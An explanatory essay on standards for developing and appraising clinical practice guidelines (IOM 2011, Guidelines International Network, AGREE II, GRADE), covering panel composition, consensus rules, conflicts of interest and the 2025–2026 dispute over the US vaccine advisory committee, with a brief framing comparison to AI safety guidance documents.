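# Standards for trustworthy clinical guidelines, and what they would ask of AI safety best-practice documents

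## What clinical guidelines are and why standards were written for them

A clinical practice guideline recommends how to care for patients with a particular condition, such as asthma or colon cancer. Doctors and patients use guidelines to choose between treatments, tests and doing nothing, and insurers may use them to decide what to pay for. Hardly any reader can repeat the work behind a guideline, so since about 1990, committees of doctors and researchers have written standards for developing guidelines and tools for judging published ones. Readers of safety advice for companies that train AI models are in much the same position, because they must decide whether to trust a document without having seen how it was made.

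Many histories count the American Academy of Pediatrics' 1938 book on infectious diseases among the first clinical guidelines in the United States. Most early guidelines simply recorded the opinions of leading specialists. The best-known standards for guidelines come from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies. The report describes how relying on specialists' opinions came to look inadequate. From the 1970s on, researchers found that doctors in different districts treated seemingly similar patients very differently. A study by the RAND research institute judged one common operation, on the arteries of the neck, inappropriate in 32 percent of cases. The medical literature also grew too large for doctors to keep up with. By one estimate, a specialist in adult medicine would have had to read 33 articles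 every day of the year to stay up to date.

Many of the organisations that produce guidelines, or guideline bodies, are specialty societies, the professional associations of cardiologists, radiologists and so on. Others are charities devoted to one disease, government agencies, health plans and commercial companies. The World Health Organization also writes guidelines, and Bohren and colleagues (2025) describe this as one of its core functions. By 2011 an international database listed more than 3,700 guidelines from 39 countries. In a 2003 survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, the average budget for a single American guideline was $200,000, and distributing it could cost as much again.

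### From a question to a recommendation

A guideline body first chooses a topic and convenes a panel to agree on the recommendations. The panel usually includes specialists in the disease and methodologists, who are experts in reviewing evidence and making guidelines. It may also include patients.

The panel then breaks the topic into questions narrow enough to answer with research. Each question usually specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome, a form that *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains in detail. In an invented example, a panel wants to know whether adults who wake with leg cramps at least twice a week (the population) have fewer cramps (the outcome) if they stretch their calves every night (the intervention) than if they do nothing (the comparison).

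To answer the question, the panel needs a systematic review, which is a study that finds, selects and appraises all the research on a question. Before looking at any results, the reviewers write down where they will search, which studies will count and how they will judge each study's flaws. Otherwise, they could choose the studies that agree with them. The Institute of Medicine warned that panels may "cherry pick" this way even when a good systematic review is available. Some reviews also combine the results of separate studies into one estimate, which is called meta-analysis. Suppose the review on cramps finds two small randomised trials, in which chance decided who stretched. On average, the people who stretched had two fewer cramps a week.

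The most widely used system for judging how far the panel should believe that figure is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 110 organisations in 19 countries have adopted it, according to *Analysis of European Association of Urology Guidelines 2023*. Under GRADE, the panel first rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty here means the panel's confidence that the estimated effect is close to the truth. Each rating has a fixed meaning. For example, one Peruvian guideline body, whose definitions appear in *Comparison of clinical practice guidelines methods to reach diagnostic test recommendations*, uses "very low" when the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

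The rating starts from the design of the studies. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens to people who did or did not get a treatment, normally start lower. The panel then looks for reasons to move the rating. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a set of recommendations on food allergy in children, lists the usual ones. A serious concern of any of these kinds takes the rating down one level, and a very serious concern takes it down two:

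- risk of bias, when the way researchers ran the studies could have distorted the results;
- inconsistency, when the studies disagree;
- indirectness, when the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question;
- imprecision, when there are too few data to pin the effect down;
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed in a drawer.

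Observational evidence can also move up, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The patients in the cramp trials knew whether they were stretching, which may have biased their counts of cramps, so the evidence drops one level for bias. It drops another for imprecision because there were few patients, which takes it from high to low.

The panel rates the strength of its recommendation separately, as strong or conditional (some guideline bodies write "weak"). Here it weighs the benefits against the harms and considers what patients value, along with matters such as cost and feasibility. Certainty still sets a limit. In general, as Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, explains, a panel should make a strong recommendation only when certainty is high or moderate. High certainty does not force a strong recommendation, however, since patients may reasonably differ over whether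 a well-proven benefit is worth a well-proven side effect. The invented panel might end up with this:

> For adults who wake with leg cramps at least twice a week, we suggest calf stretching every night rather than no treatment. (Conditional recommendation, low certainty of evidence.)

Panels customarily write "we suggest" for a conditional recommendation and "we recommend" for a strong one. A doctor who knows this convention can tell from two lines that stretching is worth offering, that the panel is far from sure it works, and that a patient can reasonably decline it. Before publication, the guideline body sends the draft to outside reviewers, and the panel considers their comments. The published guideline should include a date for its next review.

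### What readers could not see

Many guidelines were not developed this way. In 1989 the US Congress created a federal agency, the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, whose tasks included writing guidelines. The agency asked the Institute of Medicine for advice, and in 1992 an institute committee reported that users had no way to assess the methods or products of different guideline bodies. The agency went on to publish about 20 guidelines. In 1995, back surgeons who disagreed with its guideline on lower back pain mounted a political campaign, and members of Congress threatened to withdraw the agency's funding. The agency stopped writing guidelines and instead paid for systematic reviews that others could use.

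Two large reviews, both summarised by the Institute of Medicine, then measured the problem. In 1999 Shaneyfelt and colleagues checked 279 guidelines, published between 1985 and 1997, against a list of quality indicators. Guidelines met 36.9 percent of the indicators at the start of the period and 50.4 percent at the end. Fewer than a fifth specified how their evidence had been found, and at least a quarter cited no literature. In 2000 Grilli and colleagues checked 431 guidelines from specialty societies against three criteria. Of these, 67 percent did not describe the kinds of people involved, 88 percent did not explain how studies had been searched for, and 82 percent did not explicitly rate their recommendations. Twenty-two guidelines, or 5 percent, met all three criteria.

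Both teams saw improvement over time, but a smaller comparison in 2003 complicates that. Hasenfeld and Shekelle compared 17 of the federal agency's guidelines with newer ones on the same topics from other guideline bodies, and called the newer ones "sharply and disturbingly poorer in methodological quality". All 17 of the agency's guidelines drew on a multidisciplinary panel and a systematic review. So the agency had stopped producing guidelines even though its methods were some of the most rigorous in the country, and that rigour had done little to protect it from the surgeons.

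These reviews mostly measured reporting. A panel can search the literature well and fail to mention it, so a poor result doesn't show that the recommendations were wrong. But it does leave readers unable to tell careful work from careless work, which matters most when guidelines disagree. By about 2010 the main American database of guidelines had identified at least 25 conditions with conflicting guidelines. In 2008, for example, two guidelines on screening for colorectal cancer came out within six months of each other. One supported newer tests, including a DNA test of stool, but gave only a brief account of how its panel had reviewed the evidence and didn't explain how the panel had reached agreement. The other did not recommend the newer tests and was based on a commissioned systematic review.

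Failing to explain its methods can harm a guideline body even when its advice is sound. In 2006 the Infectious Diseases Society of America advised against antibiotics for patients whose symptoms persist for six months or more after the recommended treatment for Lyme disease. Patient advocates objected, and Connecticut's attorney general, who had actively supported them, opened an antitrust investigation. His office questioned how the society had chosen its panel, what conflicts of interest the members had and whether outsiders could contribute. The guideline included ratings of the evidence but did not describe how the society had chosen the panel or how the panel had worked. After nearly 18 months and $250,000 in legal fees, the society agreed to a one-time review by a new panel, which unanimously upheld the original advice.

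### The request from Congress and the new definition

In 2008 the Institute of Medicine recommended common standards for guidelines and for the systematic reviews they rely on. Congress took up the idea the same year in a Medicare law that called for a study of "the best methods used in developing clinical practice guidelines". The institute set up one committee for systematic reviews and another for guidelines. The guideline committee went through more than 2,500 articles and took public testimony. In 2011 it published eight standards, divided into 20 specific rules. It defined a standard as a procedure essential to "scientifically valid, transparent, and reproducible results".

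The committee also changed the definition of a guideline. In 1990 the Institute of Medicine had defined guidelines as "systematically developed statements to assist practitioner and patient decisions" about appropriate care in specific circumstances. A group of eminent specialists could satisfy that definition by meeting in an orderly way and writing down what they agreed on. The 2011 definition calls guidelines "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care" and requires the recommendations to be informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives.

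The conditions exclude consensus statements, expert advice and "appropriate use criteria" (which set out when a test or procedure is suitable). The committee granted that such documents may be useful, but it wanted readers to be able to assume that a certain kind of work had gone into anything called a "guideline".

A field with little research can still have guidelines under the new definition. For rare cancers, there may be no good studies, and some guideline bodies might conclude that they can't meet the requirement for a systematic review. The committee said that a systematic review that finds no high-quality studies still meets the standard. In that case, the panel should plainly describe the gap in the evidence and how far it relied on opinion and clinical experience to fill it.

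### Three documents side by side

The eight standards drew praise, but also complaints that they were too long and too costly to follow. A year later, the trustees of the Guidelines International Network, an association of 93 organisations and 89 individuals from 46 countries, proposed 11 components as a minimum that even a modestly funded group could meet. Qaseem, Forland and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines International Network*, wrote that many guideline bodies found lists like the earlier one "aspirational but infeasible to follow in entirety". They chose the components by informal consensus among themselves, while noting that formal consensus methods give less biased results. They said they meant to start a debate. The network did not make the components a condition for listing a guideline in its own library.

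AGREE (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation) is older than both and has a different purpose. It is a questionnaire of 23 items, grouped into six domains, that readers use to score an existing guideline. *Development and validation of an international appraisal instrument for assessing the quality* (2003) reports two rounds of testing. In the first, 194 appraisers tried a draft on 100 guidelines from 11 countries. After revisions, 70 new appraisers tried it on three guidelines per country. The 2010 revision, AGREE II, kept the same domains.

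The table matches the three documents by subject. The numbers are those of the standards, components and domains in the originals.

| | Institute of Medicine standards | Guidelines International Network components | AGREE II domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2011 | 2012 | 2003, revised 2010 |
| Authors | Expert committee, at the request of Congress | The network's board of trustees | International group of researchers |
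| Intended users | Mainly US guideline bodies | Guideline bodies in any country | Anyone who appraises a guideline |
| Purpose | To guide the making | To guide the making, as a minimum | To judge the finished text |
| Scope | No separate standard | 4. Scope | 1. Scope and purpose |
| Openness about method and money | 1. Transparency | 2. Decision-making process; 5. Methods; 11. Financial support | 3. Rigour of development; 6. Editorial independence |
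| Conflicts of interest | 2. Management of conflicts | 3. Conflicts of interest | 6. Editorial independence |
| Panel | 3. Group composition | 1. Group composition | 2. Stakeholder involvement |
| Finding the evidence | 4. Use of systematic reviews | 6. Evidence reviews | 3. Rigour of development |
| Rating evidence and recommendations | 5. Evidence foundations and strength | 8. Rating | No separate domain |
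| Wording | 6. Articulation | 7. Recommendations | 4. Clarity of presentation |
| Outside comment | 7. External review | 9. Peer review and consultation | 3. Rigour of development |
| Keeping up to date | 8. Updating | 10. Expiration and updating | 3. Rigour of development |
| Putting advice into practice | No separate standard | No separate component | 5. Applicability |

The three lists cover much the same subjects but differ in how much they demand. For example, the committee says nobody with a conflict of interest should chair a panel, while the network's trustees set no such bar and asked panels to disclose each conflict and explain how they dealt with it. AGREE II is the narrowest of the three, because its users judge the process and how well the guideline body reported it, but not the medical advice or the quality of the studies behind it. A guideline could therefore score well even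 if it recommended the wrong treatment, as long as the panel searched thoroughly and documented every step.

The Institute of Medicine committee found no experiment showing that formal guidance for guideline bodies improves patient care. It did have observational evidence that guidelines from structured programmes tend to be of higher quality. The structure may not be the reason, though, since organisations with such programmes probably also have more money and more trained staff.

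The Institute of Medicine, now called the National Academy of Medicine, has not revised its standards since 2011. *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* reports two small surveys of professional guideline developers in the United States. In the first, only two of 22 respondents thought the standards met current and future needs, though 11 called most aspects fine but subject to review. In the second, 24 of 25 said the transparency standard still holds. Some respondents questioned whether stricter standards improve guidelines or only make them more expensive.

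## Who sits on the panel and how it reaches a decision

The Institute of Medicine's standard 3 covers the make-up of a guideline panel. Under standard 3.1, the panel should be "multidisciplinary and balanced", with methodologists, clinicians and people from the groups the guideline will affect. Standard 3.2 adds a current or former patient, and a patient advocate or someone from a patient or consumer organisation. These lay members should take part at least when the panel frames its questions and when it reviews the draft. Under standard 3.3, panels should help them to contribute, for instance by training them to appraise evidence. Someone who has had leg cramps for years knows what a bad night is like, but may need training to see why two small trials leave a panel unsure. The Institute conceded that its rules on involving patients and the public might look expensive.

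AGREE II covers similar ground more loosely. In the AGREE Next Steps Consortium's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation II Instrument* (2009), item 4 covers whether the panel includes people from all the relevant professional groups, item 5 whether the guideline body sought the views and preferences of the target population, and item 6 whether the guideline clearly defines its intended users. As worded, item 5 does not require a patient on the panel, so a survey might be enough. The first version of AGREE had an item on trying out the guideline with its users before publication, but the consortium deleted it and moved the idea into the guidance for another item.

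Neither document sets numbers for "balanced" or "relevant", so a guideline body could seat eleven heart surgeons, one statistician and two patients and argue that it had complied. Some projects do set numbers, which anyone can check by counting. *A minimum data set*, which chose what future studies of a spinal cord disease should measure, set a minimum of one in five participants with lived experience and a maximum of half who were spinal surgeons.

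Recruiting the right panel members can be harder than writing the rule about who should be included. *Development and Updating of Clinical Practice Guidelines* (van der Lee, Mostovaya and colleagues, 2026) describes an obstetrics project that began in 2018 with professionals and patient representatives from the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom. Despite considerable effort, the organisers recruited only one midwife. Paediatric organisations never answered invitations to send a specialist in newborns, and their absence caused difficulties when the draft went out for comment.

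### Reaching agreement

The Institute of Medicine's eight standards don't specify how a panel should vote or how large a majority it needs. The Institute only wanted panels to describe and explain any differences of opinion about each recommendation. AGREE II also leaves the choice of method open, with an item on whether the guideline clearly describes how the panel reached its recommendations.

If a panel decides by talking until nobody objects, rank may influence the decision more than it should. *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development* (2002), an observational study, points to "clear status hierarchies" in medicine and its allied professions. A midwife, for example, may not want to contradict a professor of obstetrics in front of the professor's colleagues.

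Formal consensus methods reduce this pressure by having members rate each option in private, before and after they learn what the others think. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes the common ones. In the nominal group technique, members meet for a discussion led by a facilitator. In a Delphi survey, members never meet, but the organisers send them a summary of each round's results and they can then revise their answers. The RAND/UCLA method combines a facilitated meeting with ratings before and after it.

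Carpenter and colleagues ran 16 groups that met in person. Members first rated 64 statements by post, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). At the meeting, each member had a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of the group's ratings. The group discussed each statement in turn, and members then rated it again in private. Opinions converged in these groups and in four more that worked only by post. For each point between a member's first rating and the group's median, the second rating moved about 0.3 points toward the median. It is unclear from the ratings whether members learned from one another or merely gave way.

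A panel then needs a rule for deciding whether it has agreed. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* describes the rule in the RAND/UCLA manual, which divides the nine-point scale into three regions (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). A panel of eight to ten members agrees if no more than two ratings fall outside the region that contains the median. The panel rates a treatment "appropriate" if the median is in the top region and the members agree. If the median is in the middle region, or the members don't agree, the rating is "uncertain".

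Suppose every surgeon on a nine-member panel rates an operation 8 and every other doctor rates it 5. The result then depends only on how many surgeons are on the panel. With three surgeons, the median is 5 and the operation is classed as uncertain. With six, the median is 8, but the operation is still uncertain because three ratings fall outside the top region. With seven, it is classed as appropriate.

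Other projects set different thresholds for agreement. *Spine endoscopic surgery establishment for disc disease (Neurocore-SENSED)* counted 75 percent as strong agreement and 66 to 74 percent as moderate agreement. Six votes out of nine would count as moderate agreement there but fail under the RAND/UCLA rule. A guideline that reports only that "the panel reached consensus" therefore leaves out the threshold, which a reader needs.

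High agreement can also come from inviting people who already agree. For *Best Practices for Chiropractic Management of Patients with Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain*, 58 of the 62 Delphi panellists were chiropractors, and first-round agreement on every statement was between 87 and 100 percent. Agreement among chiropractors about chiropractic care is weak evidence that other professions would agree, although the statements may have been sensible and well drafted. Members of the same profession don't always agree, though. The project on endoscopic spine surgery had a panel made up entirely of surgeons, most of whom performed the procedure daily or weekly, and they failed to agree on 84 of 183 items.

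### Same treatments, different raters

Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, analyzed the ratings of a single RAND panel. Its nine doctors had rated how appropriate it would be to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's largest artery, in 782 situations. The three vascular surgeons, who perform the operation, gave an average rating of 5.1, against 4.5 for the other six doctors. For 221 situations, the panel also rated how necessary the operation was, and the gap was wider, at 6.8 against 5.8.

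The surgical societies' own recommendations on the same operation differed markedly from the panel's ratings. The panel's three surgeons agreed with the societies more than the other panelists did, and Herrin and colleagues concluded that this split explained the difference between the two documents. A reader who compared only the published results would have seen that the two expert groups disagreed, but not that the panel itself was divided in the same way.

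*Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) describes a panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries who rated 842 possible uses of two treatments for blocked heart arteries. Surgeons perform bypass operations, and cardiologists open the artery from inside with a balloon. Depending on the patient's condition, the surgeons rated the balloon procedure 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists did, and bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. Although surgeons know bypass surgery best, expertise alone can't explain why each specialty favoured its own procedure. Nationality mattered less, although the Spanish members rated the balloon procedure higher than average for three of four conditions.

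Carpenter and colleagues had the largest sample, with 346 participants in 20 groups. Half the groups contained only general practitioners, and the other half also included mental health professionals. Participants rated four treatments (two behavioural therapies, a brief talking therapy and antidepressants) for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. Some groups received a systematic review. Profession made more difference to the ratings than age or sex. In the researchers' statistical model, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. Discussion did not close the gap over cognitive behavioural therapy, because mental health professionals moved towards the therapy slightly more than general practitioners did between the two rounds.

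Carpenter and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found the same tendency for people who provide a treatment to usually rate it more favourably than people who don't. They criticised much of that work for treating one doctor's many ratings as independent, which makes results look more precise than they are. Their own experiment corrected for this, but only about 6 percent of the general practitioners they invited took part, and volunteers may have stronger views than other doctors.

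These differences are small on a nine-point scale, and most recommendations would probably be the same without them. They matter when a treatment's rating is near a boundary, which is often where doctors want guidance. The studies can't show whose ratings were better for patients. They justify mixing specialties to expose disagreement, and a panel that then hides the disagreement loses much of the benefit. If Herrin and colleagues' panel had published its ratings by specialty, readers could have seen the split without a second study.

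### What patient members can change

Those three studies compared kinds of doctors, so they offer no direct evidence on patient members. The main argument for including patients is that research can estimate how much a drug helps and how often it causes nausea, but can't settle how much nausea the benefit is worth. Doctors on the panel can guess what patients would say, and patients can correct them. This argument is plausible, but it is much weaker support than repeated measurements of real panels.

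Voting rules can cancel the effect of including patients. Standard 3.2 provides for a minimum of two lay members. On a nine-member RAND panel, both could give a treatment the lowest possible rating while the seven professionals gave it 8, and the published result would be "appropriate", with agreement. The panel in the i-CONSENT study, which rated recommendations on informed consent for medical research, had five patient representatives among its 14 members. Five ratings outside the median's region are enough to prevent agreement on a panel of that size, so the patient representatives could have blocked a recommendation if they voted together. Two lay members on a nine-member panel could not, and a written record of dissent may be the only evidence that they disagreed.

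Patients may influence a guideline more by helping to choose its questions than by voting on its recommendations. If a panel never asks whether a treatment lets people sleep or go back to work, the reviewers won't look for evidence on it. In the obstetrics project that van der Lee and colleagues describe, the chair and one other member chose the clinical questions without wide consultation, and only the Netherlands had organised patient participation from the start. The organisers now recommend involving patient representatives from every country at the outset, with adequate funding and clear guidance.

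### Who should lead

Under standard 3.1, the panel should include both methodologists and specialists, but guideline-makers disagree about which of them should make the final decision. Some would let methodologists decide, with specialists advising them by explaining the disease, answering questions and correcting factual errors. They can point to the studies of mixed panels. If surgeons favour surgery and cardiologists favour balloon angioplasty, letting either group decide builds a preference into the advice before the panel has read any trials. Methodologists earn nothing from either procedure and know how weak studies mislead.

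Defenders of specialist-led panels reply that methodologists often need facts they wouldn't think to ask about. A well-run trial may have used a dose that doctors abandoned years ago, or excluded the frail patients who fill most clinics. An outsider could rate its evidence as direct when a specialist would see that it wasn't. Choosing the cases to rate also takes clinical knowledge. Murphy, Black and colleagues advise in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* that both the research literature and the clinicians in the group should inform which details of a patient's situation the panel considers. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, RAND panels rely more on clinical experts than some other consensus methods do, and a typical nine-member panel has five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates.

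If professional societies reject a guideline, their members may never use it. Rigorous methods did not protect the federal agency's guideline programme from the back surgeons' campaign in 1995. In the obstetrics project, the panel agreed on its recommendations, but one country's professional society disagreed and changed two of them, on steroid injections before birth, to fit national practice.

Methodologists answer that if specialists accept a guideline because it favours their own procedures, the guideline has gained readers by serving patients worse. That is a fair reply to the argument from popularity, but it does not address the outdated dose. Generalists are not neutral either. Carpenter and colleagues noted that doctors were prescribing antidepressants for chronic fatigue despite a lack of research showing that they worked. The general practitioners in their experiment rated those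 drugs slightly higher than the mental health professionals did, so leaving the specialists off that panel would not have removed the bias towards a familiar treatment.

The Institute of Medicine took a position between the two camps. It counts income from treating a disease as a conflict of interest, so a surgeon who earns a living from an operation should not chair a panel on it, though the panel may need the surgeon as a member. The obstetrics project divided the work in a way that meets most of the objections. An information specialist searched the literature, two panel members independently selected the studies, and a methodologist wrote the summaries and rated the certainty of the evidence. Pairs of panel members then drafted the practical considerations, and the whole panel agreed on the recommendations. Specialists could spot an irrelevant trial but did not grade the research on their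 own treatments. None of these sources reports a trial comparing this arrangement with the alternatives, but it assigns each group to the tasks where its knowledge is strongest and its preferences do least harm.

### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

All these rules rest on the assumption that whoever appoints the panel wants it to be competent and balanced. That assumption has been tested at the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which makes vaccine recommendations to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Recommendations that the CDC adopts influence insurance coverage, and the committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme for children covers.

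In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the vaccine committee and appointed replacements. Kennedy said that persistent conflicts of interest had compromised the committee, that it had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines, and that only a clean sweep would restore public trust. Later that year, Kanter and colleagues reported in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* that the share of members disclosing a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to about 5 percent in 2024. On a committee of 17, 5 percent is roughly one person, far below the Institute of Medicine's limit, which allows members with conflicts as long as they are a minority.

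Disclosure figures miss whatever members fail to disclose, and they don't fully answer the charge of rubber-stamping. Vaccine experts could favour vaccines for the same reason surgeons favour surgery, without taking any company's money. The research on panels suggests addressing this by adding other disciplines and publishing disagreements, rather than by replacing every member at once, which removes the knowledge the panel needs to interpret the evidence.

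Before the change, working groups reviewed the research and the committee discussed it in public. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), the committee's framework covered benefits and harms, public health importance, values, acceptability, use of resources, equity and feasibility. The committee then voted and sent its recommendation to the CDC's director. The new members soon changed long-standing advice. *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* (Lee, 2025) reported that in September 2025 they recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B. They also weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines at that meeting and for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns in December. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number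 of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled that Kennedy had broken the law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the cuts to the childhood schedule. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government appealed only against the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why blocking them was legally justified.

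The law requiring balanced panels gave the court grounds to stop a panel but no means of assembling a better one. The committee did not meet after the ruling because it lacked enough members for a valid vote, and by the October hearing it had cancelled two meetings. The government argued that the court might block any new appointees too. Meanwhile, vaccines kept changing. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, reported that regulators had recently approved a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told an infectious disease conference that the CDC had not discussed advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines since 2024.

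Medical societies began to publish their own recommendations. Walensky praised the Vaccine Integrity Project, an independent effort based at the University of Minnesota, for publishing its search methods so that others could check how it reached its conclusions. But a society can't decide what the federal children's programme covers. Jason Goldman, the immediate past president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said they lacked the resources to replace a properly functioning committee. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter, is one of the plaintiffs, so its account of the disruption comes from one side of the dispute. The societies have little reason, though, to exaggerate the limits of their own substitute.

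Standard 3 contains no rule about who may appoint or dismiss a panel, so an official who objected to a panel's advice could dismiss its members even if the guideline body followed the standard in full. Staggered fixed terms would offer some protection by preventing any one official from filling every seat at once. It would also help if the body that appoints members were separate from the one that receives their recommendations. Neither measure would help much against an official with the legal power to rewrite the rules. In June 2026 the health department gave the vaccine committee a new charter, which narrowed its role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease. The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026, and the Infectious Diseases Society has encouraged qualified colleagues to apply.

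## Rules on financial and other conflicts of interest

Kennedy justified dismissing the vaccine committee by citing its members' conflicts of interest. Guideline bodies normally use milder remedies, and begin by distinguishing interests from conflicts. An interest is any benefit or attachment a person has. It becomes a conflict when it creates a significant risk of influencing that person's judgment on the panel. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines*, give the example of a contributor who owns shares in a drug company. The shares are a conflict if the guideline examines the company's drug, but not if they are unrelated to it.

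Conflicts of interest can make readers distrust a panel even if its advice is right. The Institute of Medicine describes a dispute over guidelines for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The main funder was Eli Lilly, which was marketing a drug for the condition, and many panel members had relationships with the company. Eli Lilly and the panel maintained that the recommendations rested on high-quality randomised trials. Many other experts thought the panel had undervalued other kinds of research on standard treatments and had failed to address the drug's side effects. Nobody could check what the panel would have written without the company's money.

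### The Institute of Medicine's rules

Standard 2 has four parts, arranged roughly in the order they apply to a panel. Under standard 2.1, candidates declare their interests in writing to the panel's conveners before the conveners choose its members. The declaration should cover all current and planned activities that could produce a conflict and fall within the guideline's possible scope. These activities may be commercial, noncommercial (such as a research grant from a charity), intellectual, institutional, or connected with representing patients and the public. Commercial activities explicitly include services that provide a substantial proportion of a clinician's income, so a surgeon who earns much of their income from an operation has to declare it as well as any consulting fees. Patient representatives have to declare their interests too, for instance if their charity takes money from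 a drug company.

Under Standard 2.2, the prospective panel should discuss all its members' conflicts before work starts, and each member should explain how theirs could influence the process or a particular recommendation. This explanation is more useful than a list of company names. If a cardiologist mentions having run one of the three trials that the panel is about to grade, the others know to be careful when grading that trial.

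Standard 2.3 requires divestment. Members should sell any investments that they or their families hold in organisations whose interests the recommendations could affect. They should also stay out of those organisations' marketing activities and advisory boards. Selling shares removes the prospect of future gain, but it can't undo a long relationship with a company. Few guideline bodies seem to have adopted the idea. *Policies on Conflicts of Interest in Health Care Guideline Development* (Morciano, Basevi and colleagues, 2016) examined 19 conflict policies from organisations that write guidelines on a wide range of topics, and found only two that mentioned preventive steps such as divestment.

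Under Standard 2.4, panel members should, whenever possible, have no conflicts of interest. The Institute accepted that a panel sometimes can't do its work without conflicted members, such as specialists who earn much of their income from the relevant services, but those members should be no more than a minority. The chair and co-chairs should have no conflicts, and funders should have no role in developing the guideline.

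None of the four parts of standard 2 provides for recusal, in which a member stays on the panel but doesn't take part in decisions that a conflict affects. A conflicted minority can therefore vote on everything. The Institute knew of a stricter practice at the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, which then allowed half of a panel to have relationships with industry but barred those members from voting on the relevant recommendations. Standard 2 also doesn't cover the publication of members' conflicts. That falls under standard 1.1, on openness about how a guideline is developed and funded, and the Institute's commentary on that standard calls for statements about members' potential conflicts.

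### The nine principles of 2015

In 2012 the Guidelines International Network asked for disclosure of conflicts of interest. In October 2015 it went well beyond that and issued nine principles, most of which appear in the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015). Schünemann, Al-Ansary and colleagues (2015), who wrote the principles with the network's trustees, accepted that some panels can't avoid all conflicts and focused on managing them fairly and openly.

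| Principle | What it requires | Compared with the Institute of Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make all possible efforts to leave out people with direct financial conflicts or relevant indirect ones, and keep members with conflicts to a minority | Similar |
| 2 | Apply the same definition and rules to every member, whatever their discipline or role, and settle this before forming the panel | Similar |
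| 3 | Use standard disclosure forms | Slightly stricter, since the Institute specifies only a written disclosure |
| 4 | Publish members' interests where users of the guideline can easily find them | More explicit |
| 5 | Declare any changes at each meeting and at regular intervals | Stricter, since standard 2 requires disclosure only before work starts |
| 6 | Appoint a chair with no direct financial or relevant indirect conflict or, if that is impossible, an unconflicted co-chair who leads the panel | Looser, since the Institute bars conflicted chairs and co-chairs alike |
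| 7 | Experts with conflicts may join the discussion of individual topics, with a balance of opinion among them | More specific about what conflicted experts may do |
| 8 | Nobody with a direct financial conflict may help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation | Stricter, since the Institute has no rule on voting |
| 9 | Make an oversight committee responsible for developing and applying the rules | Stricter, since the Institute has no such requirement |

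Principle 8 makes the largest practical difference, because a minority of conflicted members can still decide a close vote. The other rules depend on someone judging whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. Principle 9 gives that job to a separate committee, since it may otherwise fall to the chair who invited the member in question. The network has no principle on divestment and none that keeps funders out of the work.

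The word "direct" in principle 8 also leaves a gap. Schünemann and colleagues quote a definition of conflicts that lists clinical revenue and academic advancement separately from "direct financial" gain, whereas the Institute classes substantial clinical income as a direct financial interest. On the most natural reading of the two documents, a surgeon who takes no company money but earns a living by performing an operation can still vote under principle 8, although principle 1 discourages the surgeon's appointment.

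### A panel of fifteen

In an invented example, a guideline body convenes 15 people to decide when surgeons should perform a certain knee operation. Five members take payments from companies that make the instruments. Four others take no payments but earn much of their income from the operation. The remaining six have no conflicts.

If the guideline body counts only company payments, five of 15 members (33 percent) have conflicts, and the panel passes the minority rule. If it also counts clinical income, as the Institute of Medicine does, nine of 15 (60 percent) have conflicts, and the panel fails. The body could meet the stricter standard by replacing two of the nine with unconflicted members, which would leave seven of 15, or by adding four unconflicted members, which would make it nine of 19. Adding three would not be enough, because nine of 18 is exactly half.

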